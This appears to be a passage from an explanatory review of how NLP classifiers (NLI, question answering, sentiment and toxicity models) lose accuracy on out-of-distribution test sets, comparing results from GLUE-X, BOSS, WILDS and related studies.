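| Grammar (CoLA) | School exam items | 74.3 | 37.9 | 36.5 | 59.0 |
| Paraphrase, news (MRPC) | Quora questions, tweets | 92.6 | 70.0 | 22.6 | 79.3 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | NewsQA | 93.7 | 80.4 | 13.2 | 81.1 |
| Paraphrase, Quora (QQP) | News sentences, tweets | 89.8 | 77.2 | 12.6 | 78.5 |
| NLI (MNLI) | Other MNLI genres, SNLI, SICK | 89.3 | 76.9 | 12.4 | 84.1 |
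| Two-label NLI (RTE) | SciTail, HANS | 88.5 | 78.7 | 9.7 | 86.5 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | SICK | 88.1 | 81.1 | 6.9 | 80.3 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | Four review sites | 97.3 | 94.7 | 2.6 | 92.4 |

The annotators all had an undergraduate degree in English or a doctorate from an English-speaking country. Two of them labelled each example in most datasets, and ten labelled each example in SICK, a collection of sentence pairs. Yang and colleagues published two sets of human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP and wrote that they were still adjusting the scores. The overall human average is 80.1 with one set and 81.3 with the other. The sets differ most on QQP, where people led ELECTRA-large by either 1 point or 8, depending on the set.

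Some tasks with similar drops from source-data performance differ in how far the model falls below humans. ELECTRA-large lost 13 points at judging whether a sentence from a news article answers a question, but it ended up within a point of the annotators. On MNLI it lost 12 points and ended up 7 below them. The news questions are probably harder to judge or have less consistent labels, while more of the loss in NLI is due to the model. In grammar the model was 21 points behind, although people also found the exam items difficult. One item labeled unacceptable is a question about a nearby post office followed by the reply "Yes, there isn't", which is as much a contradiction as a grammatical error.

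In sentiment analysis, ELECTRA-large outscored the human annotators on the new reviews. A model could do this without understanding reviews better than people do, because review datasets usually take their labels from the writer's star rating, which a reader can't always infer from the text.

The task families that lose the most and the least are the same for BERT-base, a much weaker encoder than ELECTRA-large. It lost the most in grammar (42 points) and the least in sentiment (3.5 points). The order of the other families differs between the two models. BERT-base lost 16 points in sentence similarity, more than it lost in NLI, whereas ELECTRA-large lost only 7 points in sentence similarity.

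### Why NLI is worst in one benchmark and mild in another

The NLI models in all three benchmarks were trained on MNLI or parts of it, and the stronger ones scored between 89 and 90 on familiar data. On new data, they lost an average of about 1.5 points in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, 12 points in GLUE-X and 44 points in BOSS.

Calderon and colleagues changed only the genre. The same project collected all five genres, using the same instructions for the hypothesis writers and the same label definitions. A model that has learned the writers' habits from travel guides can still use them on telephone conversations.

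BOSS changes much more between the training and test data. People wrote the ANLI examples to make models fail. The premises in ContractNLI are legal contracts more than eighty times as long as the average MNLI premise. Removing every dataset with adversarial examples from BOSS would not change which task comes first, but the NLI figure would then come from ContractNLI alone.

A single dataset, SICK, may account for most of the NLI loss in GLUE-X. Of the other two test sets, one consists of further MNLI genres, which Yuan and colleagues left out of BOSS because they were too similar to the training data. The other is SNLI, on which their MNLI model lost only 2 points. If ELECTRA-large lost nothing on the other genres and 2 points on SNLI, it must have scored about 54% on SICK to average 76.9%. This estimate assumes that Yang and colleagues weighted the three datasets equally.

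### Question answering

Results for question answering also conflict in the same way, with a drop of 42 points in BOSS and under half a point in the study by Calderon and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues tested a single model on seven new datasets, and their results include drops between those two sizes. The model was trained on SQuAD, where it scored 93.1.

| New dataset | Source of the passages or questions | F1 | Source drop |
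|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD Shifts | Wikipedia, *New York Times*, Reddit, Amazon | 89.0 | 4.1 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia, with questions that need two articles | 74.1 | 19.1 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions with long documents | 73.2 | 20.0 |
| Natural Questions | Questions typed into Google | 64.5 | 28.6 |
| NewsQA | CNN news stories | 63.8 | 29.4 |
| AdvQA | Questions written to defeat models | 51.2 | 42.0 |
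| SearchQA | Quiz-show clues with Google results | 37.5 | 55.7 |

The model lost 4 points on SQuAD Shifts, which has new kinds of passages but questions collected in the same way as SQuAD's. It lost at least 19 points on every dataset with a different kind of question or a different way of collecting them. People who write questions while looking at a passage, as SQuAD's workers did, tend to reuse its wording more than people typing questions into Google, who haven't seen the passage. The shared wording makes the answer easier to find.

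Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) introduced SQuAD Shifts in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* and tested a wide range of SQuAD models on each kind of passage separately. Scores hardly changed on new Wikipedia articles, but F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People who answered the same questions lost little or nothing, so the Reddit posts and reviews were not simply harder to understand. New text can therefore cause a substantial loss even when the questions come from the same procedure. The 4-point loss in the table is smaller partly because it pools all four sources, and probably also because T5 is stronger than many of the models in those averages.

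Calderon and colleagues found almost no loss, which fits this pattern. They changed only the topic, staying within Wikipedia and a single set of questions. Their largest source drop was about 6 points, but their largest target drop was under 3, so most of that largest source drop came from moving to a harder topic.

Passage length and text similarity do not account for the losses in the table. TriviaQA and SearchQA both have passages more than five times as long as SQuAD's, and SimCSE gives them a similarity of 94 to each other, but the model scored 73 on TriviaQA and 37 on SearchQA. The two datasets also differ in the form of their input, which SimCSE would not capture. SearchQA's clues come from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and are statements instead of questions, and its passages are short extracts from search results joined together. The SimCSE comparison used only the passages, so it could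 not detect the difference in the questions.

The low scores on AdvQA and SearchQA probably have different causes. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a much larger model that answered from a prompt, scored 70 on SearchQA, 32 points above the fine-tuned model, but only 58 on AdvQA, 7 points above it. Much of the SearchQA loss therefore seems to come from training on SQuAD, while AdvQA was hard for both models. The comparison is imperfect because either dataset may have been in text-davinci-003's pretraining data.

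*Exploring the Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extends the evidence to more than 350 models and 16 datasets. In many cases, a model's score on familiar data was enough to predict its score on unfamiliar data, regardless of the model's design. The large differences between the rows of the table are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to T5.

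### What is left of a ranking

The size of the drop depends more on the test set than on the task. With one model and one training set per task, Yuan and colleagues measured drops from the source dataset of 2 to 53 points in NLI, 4 to 56 in question answering, 2 to 30 in toxicity detection and 11 to 34 in NER, depending on the test set. The average drops for the five tasks in BOSS differ by at most 20 points.

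Sentiment models lose little when they are tested on a different kind of review from the one they were trained on. The average loss was 2 to 3 points in both GLUE-X and the study by Calderon and colleagues, although some individual shifts caused much larger losses. The BOSS results suggest that sentiment models lose more on text other than reviews.

NER and aspect-based sentiment are the tasks most likely to have large losses under natural shifts. None of the NER datasets in BOSS is adversarial, and how they were selected barely affected the average, but the model lost 11 points on even the easiest of them. Aspect-based sentiment models lost more than 20 points on average in a design that cancels out differences in difficulty. Both tasks involve particular names or features that change between domains.

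Some of the loss may instead come from annotators following different rules about what to mark. Both sets of results combine datasets from different annotation projects, while the mild results for NLI and question answering come from domains within a single project. For NER, Yuan and colleagues had to translate between lists of entity types that only partly matched. Dividing one consistently annotated NER collection by genre, as Calderon and colleagues did with MNLI, would show how much of the loss remains when the rules stay the same.

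## Why does sentiment analysis transfer between review sites but fail on other text?

A sentiment model trained on Amazon reviews works almost as well on reviews from some other sites, but it gets about half of its answers wrong on tweets. Yuan and colleagues trained T5-large on Amazon reviews and tested it on datasets they were considering for the BOSS benchmark. It scored 92.7% on IMDb and 89.3% on Yelp, but between 47% and 75% on the three they chose: SST, SemEval and DynaSent.

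The low scores seem to have different causes. On SST, the main problem is probably the meaning of "neutral". Scores fall sharply on tweets even when all of them are positive or negative. DynaSent consists largely of sentences that an earlier model got wrong.

### How the datasets differ

| Test dataset | Texts | Average length in words | Source of the label | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
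| Amazon | Product reviews | 55 | Writer's stars | 100 | 90.9 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 229 | Writer's stars, no neutral label | 37 | 92.7 |
| Yelp | Reviews of restaurants and other businesses | 132 | Writer's stars | 49 | 89.3 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 19 | Readers | 34 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 20 | Readers | 25 | 49.9 |
| DynaSent | Sentences from Yelp, some of them edited | 14 | Readers | 57 | 47.4 |

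For Amazon and Yelp, Yuan and colleagues kept only reviews with one, three or five stars and labelled them negative, neutral and positive. IMDb uses a ten-star scale, and the dataset's developers labelled reviews with one to four stars negative and those with seven to ten positive, and left out those with five or six.

Tweets and single sentences have no star rating, so readers had to judge their sentiment. For SST, readers rated sentences on a scale from negative to positive. Yuan and colleagues kept the bottom, middle and top fifths of that scale.

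### Topic and length

Distance in topic does not explain the pattern. By the SimCSE measure, DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp is, but the model scored 42 points lower on DynaSent than on Yelp. IMDb and SST both cover films and are roughly equally far from Amazon, but the model's scores on them differ by more than 17 points.

Text length fits the results better, because all three datasets with low scores average 20 words or fewer per text. A long review usually gives several clues to the writer's opinion, while a single sentence may give only one.

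But short texts alone need not cause a large loss of accuracy. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained models on full-length IMDb reviews and tested them on SST-2, the version of SST without neutral sentences. RoBERTa fell from 94.3% on IMDb to 91.0% on SST-2. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, it fell from 95.6% to 92.8%. BERT-base lost a little over 4 points each way. These losses are much smaller than the 16 points that T5-large lost on SST with the neutral label included, but the training reviews here were also about films.

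### What "neutral" means

SST's test set in BOSS has 1,067 sentences, of which 389 are neutral. The model scored 75%, or about 265 errors, all of which could have been on neutral sentences. Yuan and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but other results suggest that many of the errors were on neutral sentences.

*DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) trained RoBERTa-base on five sentiment datasets, including the training splits of the three in the table below, and reported F1 for each label.

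| Test dataset | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 89.4 | 86.6 | 53.7 |
| Yelp | 90.5 | 89.1 | 59.4 |
| SST | 89.0 | 84.1 | 43.5 |

The neutral label was by far the hardest, even though the model had trained on data from all three sources. Its F1 was lower partly because neutral texts make up only about a fifth of each test set, and F1 tends to be lower for rarer labels. Potts and colleagues attribute the gap to the label itself, which can mean several things. A three-star review may express no opinion, or it may praise the food and complain about the service. A reader rating an SST sentence could likewise have chosen the middle of the scale because the sentence expressed no opinion, a mixed opinion or an unclear one.

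To test this, Potts and colleagues had five people relabel each sentence in SST's development set. The new instructions reserved "neutral" for sentences that reveal nothing about the author's opinion and added a separate label for mixed sentiment. Of the 229 sentences labeled neutral in SST, only 44 kept that label, while 64 became positive, 57 became negative, and 64 were mixed or had no majority label. More than 80% of the positive and negative sentences kept their labels, and only seven switched from one to the other.

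A model can learn a neutral label if the definition stays the same. A third of the Yelp reviews in BOSS have three stars, and even if all of T5-large's errors were on those reviews, it would have labelled about two-thirds of them correctly. Leaving out two-star and four-star reviews also made the three-star ones easier to recognise.

The conflict between definitions showed more directly when Potts and colleagues further fine-tuned the model from the table on growing samples of their own data. Its F1 for neutral rose on the new data and fell sharply on SST, Yelp and Amazon, while its scores for positive and negative stayed high. This is mainly a change in what the neutral label means, although they call it label shift.

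Newer models still have difficulty with the neutral label. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested fine-tuned and prompted models on Turkish shop reviews. Several prompted large models were much more competitive when the labels were only positive and negative than when neutral was included. With all three labels, they tended to call neutral reviews positive or negative. Fine-tuned versions of BERTurk, a Turkish BERT, did best overall.

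### Sentences that earlier models got wrong

The neutral label cannot explain all of T5-large's drop in accuracy on DynaSent. The test set has 4,320 sentences, a third of them neutral, and the model got about 2,270 wrong. Even if those errors included every neutral sentence, the model also got at least 29% of the positive and negative ones wrong.

Potts and colleagues collected DynaSent in two rounds:

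1. They ran the RoBERTa model described above on sentences from Yelp reviews. For half of their sample, they picked sentences that the model called positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. Five people then labelled each sentence. For the test set, Potts and colleagues chose 3,600 sentences on which at least four people agreed and the model did no better than guessing.
2. They trained a second model on the new data as well, and asked people to edit Yelp sentences until this model gave the wrong label. About 19% of the attempts succeeded. The test set has 720 of these sentences, on which the second model also did no better than guessing.

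Five-sixths of the test sentences therefore come from ordinary Yelp reviews. One sentence from the first round's training data is "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later." The model labeled it negative, but four of the five readers labeled it neutral. A model trained on whole reviews learns to predict the writer's overall opinion, and it can predict one even when a sentence expresses none.

Part of the difficulty is specific to the model used to select the sentences. On the second round's test sentences, the first model had a macro F1 of 57 and the second model had 33. T5-large wasn't used to select them, which may be why it scored 47% on DynaSent instead of the 33% expected from guessing. Its score is still a poor estimate of how well it would do on randomly chosen Yelp sentences.

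To check roughly how hard the three datasets are, we can compare the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which Yuan and colleagues prompted without training it on Amazon reviews. It scored 70% on DynaSent and 67% on SemEval, 23 and 17 points above the fine-tuned model, so much of the fine-tuned model's loss on those two datasets seems to come from training on Amazon reviews. On SST it scored 77%, only 2 points higher, as expected if SST's neutral labels are hard for any model to predict. As in question answering, its pretraining data may have included the test sets.

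### Tweets without a neutral label

Nobody chose SemEval's tweets to fool a model, so adversarial collection can't explain the low score on them. Neutral tweets that the model misclassified could account for all the errors only if at least half of the tweets were neutral.

In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) removed the neutral label and used equal numbers of positive and negative texts from IMDb, Amazon, a hotel review collection and the tweet collection Sentiment140. They trained RoBERTa-base on 10,000 texts from one source at a time. The table gives F1 averaged over eight training runs.

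| Trained on | IMDb | Amazon | Hotels | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.3 | 93.8 | 82.9 | 62.2 |
| Amazon | 90.9 | 95.4 | 90.5 | 71.0 |
| Hotels | 74.9 | 87.3 | 96.7 | 70.9 |
| Tweets | 81.9 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 85.6 |

The model trained on Amazon reviews lost 24 points on tweets. Some of that loss comes from harder or noisier test data, since even a model trained on tweets reached only 85.6. Sentiment140's developers labelled its tweets automatically from emoticons, which produces some wrong labels. But the Amazon model still scored more than 14 points below the model trained on tweets, and neither a neutral label nor adversarial selection can explain that gap, because the tweet data has neither.

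Training on more kinds of reviews did not improve results on tweets. Harkare and colleagues also tested five methods designed to improve transfer, each trained on all three review sources together. These methods scored between 69 and 71 on tweets, no better than ordinary fine-tuning on Amazon reviews alone.

Harkare and colleagues describe transfer from tweets to reviews as relatively easy, because models trained on a mix of tweets and reviews did about as well on a new review site as on their training sources. But the model trained only on tweets scored 6 to 11 points below models trained on each kind of review, which is a smaller loss than in transfer from reviews to tweets.

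Researchers do apply sentiment models to text unlike the models' training data. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) applied a RoBERTa model trained on tweets to app store reviews, acknowledged the mismatch and used manual checks to limit its effects. That model also had a neutral label, so results for only positive and negative labels may understate its loss in performance.

### Shifts from one kind of review to another

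Most shifts between types of reviews are mild. Hendrycks and colleagues divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine (American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese) and trained models on one cuisine at a time. Compared with its accuracy on the cuisine it was trained on, RoBERTa's accuracy on the others ranged from 2.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher, with an average drop of 0.9 points. Its accuracies are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests test sets of about 500 reviews, too few to distinguish a 2-point drop from chance.

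BERT-base was also trained to predict the star ratings, from one to five, of Amazon reviews in different product categories. Its accuracy held up well between men's, women's and baby clothing, but dropped when the model was trained on baby clothing reviews and tested on music reviews.

The move from hotel reviews to film reviews in the table above is an even clearer exception. The model trained on hotel reviews lost 22 points on IMDb. Its target drop was 18, which is larger than the target drop from Amazon reviews to tweets. Amazon reviews cover a much wider range of subjects than hotel reviews, so the variety of the training data may matter as much as whether the new text is a review.

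*WILDS* provides some support for this. A BERT-base model trained on four Amazon categories did slightly better on most unseen categories than one trained on the same number of book reviews. The four-category model scored 75.2% on clothing, shoes and jewellery, close to the 75.4% it scored on its training categories, but a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% there, so the target drop was nearly 8 points. The drop was 2 points on pet supplies and small or absent on most other categories.

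### New reviewers

The main Amazon task in *WILDS* tests models on new reviewers from the same site. DistilBERT, trained on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people to predict the exact number of stars, was right on 74.7% of other reviews by those people and 71.9% of reviews by new people.

Accuracy varied widely around the average, from 12% for one new reviewer to 100% for others. It was 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. If every reviewer were equally predictable, that figure would be 65.4% from chance variation alone.

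Reviewers also use stars differently. One gave five stars to shoes while complaining that the colour "fades very quickly". Another gave four stars to a product that worked well but tilted forward a little. A model given only the text has no information about how strict the writer is.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested whether seeing a person's other reviews helps a model predict their ratings. Without them, a newer encoder, nomic-embed-text, scored 72.2% on new reviewers, almost the same as DistilBERT. Adding 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings, raised accuracy to 73.4%, and accuracy at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. A person's writing therefore seems to carry a little information about how they rate products, but most of the errors remain.

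The same study reports a far larger gain on a dataset where several people judged each sentence and often disagreed. For example, two of five people called "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life" very positive, two called it somewhat positive and one called it very negative. BERT predicted individual judgements with 49.1% accuracy from the sentence alone and 90.5% when also given details such as the person's age and the region where they grew up. It would be surprising if such details explained nearly all the disagreement, so this result needs replication.

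## Why do toxicity classifiers disagree with new datasets?

In the BOSS benchmark, a classifier trained on comments from news sites correctly classified 87% of other comments from those sites. On three other toxicity datasets, its accuracy was between 57% and 69%. Many of the toxic texts in those datasets contain no slurs or swearwords, and the people who labelled them used different definitions of toxicity. The datasets also differ in how much of their text is toxic, which can change overall accuracy by tens of points even if the classifier's accuracy on toxic text and its accuracy on non-toxic text both stay the same.

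### How the four datasets were made

The training data come from Civil Comments, a company that hosted comment sections until 2017. Its comments came from independent English-language news sites, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released 1.8 million of them with toxicity ratings in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). They defined toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Ten people usually rated each comment, but some comments had more than 100 raters, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). A comment's toxicity score is the share of raters who found it toxic, and Yuan and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its score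 was at least one half.

The Implicit Hate dataset consists mainly of tweets. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (*Latent Hatred*, 2021) collected 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of prominent American hate groups and kept those with words typical of each group's ideology. They removed tweets that an existing classifier flagged as offensive, along with any that contained a word from lists of swearwords and hate terms. Three crowd workers labelled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate, with hate speech defined as disparaging people for a protected characteristic such as race or gender. ElSherief and colleagues later added more examples of the rarer kinds of implicit hate.

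Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to generate *ToxiGen*, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. They gave GPT-3 example sentences about one group, either all harmless or all hateful, and it produced more of the same kind. Each statement was given the same label as its examples, and human annotators checked the test set. For about 5% of the statements, Hartvigsen and colleagues also steered GPT-3 towards sentences that a toxicity classifier would get wrong.

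Yuan and colleagues made the AdvCivil dataset by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments. Three annotators removed texts that no longer made sense or no longer matched their label.

*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four test sets and gives their label counts, whose totals differ from those in BOSS by at most four texts. The table shows these counts beside the scores of the fine-tuned T5 model in BOSS.

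| Test set | Harmless | Toxic | Share toxic | Constant-answer score | T5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 89,543 | 7,777 | 8% | 92.0 | 87.2 |
| AdvCivil | 152 | 672 | 82% | 81.6 | 57.5 |
| Implicit Hate | 13,291 | 8,189 | 38% | 61.9 | 63.8 |
| ToxiGen | 544 | 400 | 42% | 57.6 | 68.8 |

ToxiGen is the only dataset on which the model clearly does better than always giving the same answer. It does worse than this baseline even on Civil Comments, probably because Yuan and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, which makes it flag too many comments as toxic.

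### Hate without slurs

Swearing helps identify toxic text in some datasets but hardly helps in others. ElSherief and colleagues found expletives in 3.2% of the hateful tweets in their dataset, compared with 70% in an older collection built by searching Twitter for hate terms. In ToxiGen, 98% of the statements contain no slurs or profanity.

In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and tested it on tweets. It caught 94% of the tweets that annotators had called abusive, including every one on an explicitly offensive topic, but it was poorly suited to finding sexist and racist tweets. It correctly classified only 26% of the few harmless tweets on that offensive topic. The classifier seems to have relied on offensive vocabulary, which helped it catch openly abusive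 tweets but caused false alarms on harmless ones.

Training on hate without slurs recovers part of the loss. ElSherief and colleagues tested how well Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, distinguishes implicit hate from harmless tweets. It reached 63.7% accuracy and an F1 of 55, while a BERT model trained on Implicit Hate reached 78.3% and 69. The T5 model in BOSS scored almost the same as Perspective, although its test also included explicit hate, so T5's target drop on Implicit Hate is probably about 15 points. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that fine-tuning existing classifiers on ToxiGen improved results by 7% to 19% on three collections of human-written text, including Implicit Hate.

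The BERT model still got more than a fifth of the tweets wrong. ElSherief and colleagues read 100 hateful tweets that their best model had missed. About 15 depended on coded symbols such as #WPWW, which stands for "white pride world wide", and another 15 on irony. Others required readers to know about the people in the tweet or infer a connection the writer had left unstated.

The BOSS version may be even harder because Yuan and colleagues removed hashtags when they cleaned the text. For some tweets, this may have removed the symbol that made them hateful.

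### Different definitions and annotators

"You are an idiot" is toxic by the Civil Comments definition but is not hate speech in Implicit Hate, because the insult has nothing to do with a protected characteristic. ElSherief and colleagues give "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" as an example of implicit hate, but raters looking for rudeness might not label it toxic because it is calmly worded. A model that had learned the Civil Comments definition perfectly would therefore still make errors on Implicit Hate. Having people relabel a sample of the tweets by the Civil Comments definition would show how many of the errors come from the difference in definitions.

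Datasets can use the same label for different kinds of content. In their review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), Yin and Zubiaga describe a comparison in which "hate speech" in one Twitter dataset was very different from "hate speech" in another, and closer to "identity hate" in a dataset from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Models trained on two other Twitter datasets did well on each other's data, which the researchers attributed to similar search terms. Converting labels between datasets adds more mismatches. Shahi and Majchrzak point out in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (2025) that some projects ask only whether a post is hateful, while others separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones, or racist posts from sexist ones.

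Annotators also disagree even when they have the same instructions. All three crowd workers gave the same label to only 46% of the tweets in Implicit Hate. When ElSherief and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort implicit hate into finer categories, agreement was below 30%, so they trained three research assistants to do it instead.

In Civil Comments, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters find it toxic, so one rater's vote can decide the label. Some labels near that threshold look arbitrary. In examples printed by O'Brien and colleagues, a comment calling Donald Trump "selfish, arrogant, clueless" is labelled harmless, while one complaining that some people have a "talent at backstabbing" is labelled toxic. A model can't consistently get such cases right, even on data like its training data.

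### Different shares of toxic text

Hartvigsen and colleagues compare 11 datasets in which the hateful share runs from 5% to 100%. An average over such datasets can be misleading, as it is in O'Brien and colleagues' results. Their BERT model, fine-tuned on Civil Comments, averaged 53.9% on AdvCivil, Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, while calling every text toxic would average 54.0%. Falcon-7B, a larger model that answered from examples in its prompt, averaged 59.1%, slightly above the 58.8% of their fine-tuned T5-large. But Falcon scored 17% on Civil Comments. Since 92% of those comments are harmless, it must have wrongly flagged at least three-quarters of all the comments as toxic. Its high average on the new datasets came largely from AdvCivil, where calling nearly everything toxic works well.

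*How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) avoided the problem by resampling each dataset to 30% hate before testing how well classifiers transfer between targeted groups. The share of abusive posts in the training data may also matter. Yin and Zubiaga cite a 2019 study which concluded that a larger share helps a model on dissimilar datasets, but they found little consistency across studies about which dataset properties help.

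### Why accuracy on AdvCivil falls as accuracy on Civil Comments rises

Yuan and colleagues trained many models on Civil Comments, varying model size, training length, number of examples and number of trainable weights. In most tasks, models that did better on familiar data also did better on new data. On AdvCivil they did worse, and the scores fell along two straight lines.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts that work on Civil Comments. The edits in AdvCivil keep the meaning but break these shortcuts, so the models that rely on them most lose the most performance. This is plausible, but the label counts could explain at least part of the result more simply.

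Calling every comment toxic would score 8% on Civil Comments and 82% on AdvCivil, while calling every comment harmless would score 92% and 18%. The prompted models T0-3B and LLaMA-7B came within about three points of these extremes. A program that ignored the text and answered "toxic" at random half the time would score about 50% on both sets. Varying that rate from zero to 100% and plotting the program's scores on one set against its scores on the other would give a straight, downward-sloping line, even though the program had not learned a shortcut or anything else.

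The same thing happens with a classifier that does read the text. Suppose it flags comments that score above a toxicity threshold, and we test it on two sets of 100 comments, one with the Civil Comments mix (8 toxic, 92 harmless) and one with the AdvCivil mix (82 toxic, 18 harmless). Suppose also that in both sets it catches the same share of the toxic comments and passes the same share of the harmless ones. The rates below are invented.

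| Threshold | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments passed | Accuracy, Civil Comments mix | Accuracy, AdvCivil mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 70% | 7.2 + 64.4 = 71.6% | 73.8 + 12.6 = 86.4% |
| Middle | 75% | 85% | 6.0 + 78.2 = 84.2% | 61.5 + 15.3 = 76.8% |
| High | 50% | 95% | 4.0 + 87.4 = 91.4% | 41.0 + 17.1 = 58.1% |

Raising the threshold adds 20 points on one mix and takes away 28 on the other, though neither set has harder comments. If r is the share of toxic comments caught and s the share of harmless comments passed, then

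accuracy on the Civil Comments mix = 0.08r + 0.92s

accuracy on the AdvCivil mix = 0.82r + 0.18s

A change that lowers r by one point and raises s by x points helps on the first mix if x is more than 0.08/0.92 (about 0.09) and hurts on the second if x is less than 0.82/0.18 (about 4.6). Most realistic threshold changes fall between those limits, so they help on the first mix and hurt on the second. Longer training or a larger model could have a similar effect if it makes the classifier flag fewer comments.

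The label counts also fit the pattern Yuan and colleagues describe for the other two datasets, Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, where scores start above the Civil Comments score, rise more slowly and end up below it. A model that moves from calling everything toxic to calling everything harmless goes from 8% to 92% accuracy on Civil Comments, from 38% to 62% on Implicit Hate and from 42% to 58% on ToxiGen.

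But label shift is unlikely to explain the whole loss on AdvCivil. If the fine-tuned T5 model caught the same share of toxic comments and passed the same share of harmless ones on both sets, its scores of 87.2% and 57.5% would mean that it caught only 50% of toxic comments and passed 90% of harmless ones. Catching only 50% would be surprisingly low for a model trained on equal numbers of each, so the edits probably made toxic comments harder to recognise as well.

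An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports this. They had a language model paraphrase each test comment four times and averaged BERT's predictions over the original and the paraphrases. BERT's average accuracy on the three new datasets rose from 53.9% to 64.7%, and its accuracy on Civil Comments rose from 88.5% to 90.6%. Much of the gain on the new datasets was probably on AdvCivil, where a paraphrase can correct the typos. With paraphrasing, BERT scored about 65% on each of the other two, close to what the T5 model in BOSS scored without paraphrasing. Changing the threshold instead would usually have raised accuracy on either Civil Comments or AdvCivil and lowered it on the other.

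Reporting r and s separately for each model in the BOSS plot would largely settle the question. If r fell on AdvCivil but stayed the same on Civil Comments, the edits would be the cause. If r fell equally on both, the models would be flagging fewer comments overall.

### Comments that mention particular groups

A classifier can also fail on some comments from the same source as its training data. Borkan and colleagues had people mark which groups are mentioned in 450,000 of the comments in Civil Comments. Toxic comments make up 8% of the full dataset, but 15% of comments that mention men, 21% of those that mention transgender people and 28% of those that mention gay people. Because the mention of a group helps predict the label, a model can learn to use it as a shortcut.

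Borkan and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold or the share of toxic text. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. One version compares harmless texts that mention a group with toxic texts that do not. On simple artificial sentences, an early version of Perspective had an AUC of 0.43 for the word "homosexual", which means that harmless sentences with the word got higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences without it more often than not.

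Perspective's developers then added training data to even out how often comments containing such words were toxic, and the figure rose to 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was mainly in those under 100 characters, where the developers had added most of the new data. Results across comments of all lengths changed much less.

The CivilComments task in WILDS measures how accurately classifiers label comments that mention different identities. Koh and colleagues grouped comments by which of eight identities they mention and whether they are toxic, which gives 16 overlapping groups, and reported the lowest accuracy in any group. A fine-tuned DistilBERT correctly classified 92.2% of all test comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments raised accuracy in the worst group to about 69% and lowered average accuracy by about 2 points.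 Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from the rarity of toxic comments in the training data rather than from mentions of identities alone.

### Safety classifiers for chatbots

Conversations with chatbots are a newer source of text for toxicity classifiers. LMSYS, the research group behind the Chatbot Arena website, considered data from real conversations essential, so it built a separate test set, *ToxicChat* (2023), from what people typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot. A polite request for a hateful joke contains no insult, so a classifier trained on comment sections may have seen few examples like it.

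Shahi and Majchrzak's 2025 survey found that many studies still focus on a single platform or language, so their results don't guarantee that a classifier will work elsewhere. A change of location within the same platform can matter much less. In Rammouz and colleagues' tests on tweets, accuracy varied little between places in the United States.

Shahi and Majchrzak also report that combining datasets can improve classifiers. This should help most with unfamiliar vocabulary, since one dataset can contain coded language that another lacks. But if the datasets use different definitions of toxicity, similar texts may have conflicting labels, and a developer would first need to relabel some of them using a single definition.

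## Why do natural language inference models fail on some datasets and not on others?

A model fine-tuned on MNLI transfers well to some natural language inference (NLI) datasets and hardly at all to others. In BOSS, the T5 model that scored 89.4% on MNLI lost 2 points on SNLI, but between 26 and 53 points on WANLI, ContractNLI and ANLI. MNLI and SNLI were built in almost the same way, which left patterns that let a model label many sentence pairs correctly without comparing the sentences' meanings. Those patterns aren't reliable in the other three datasets, each of which is also difficult for its own reasons.

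### Clues in the hypothesis

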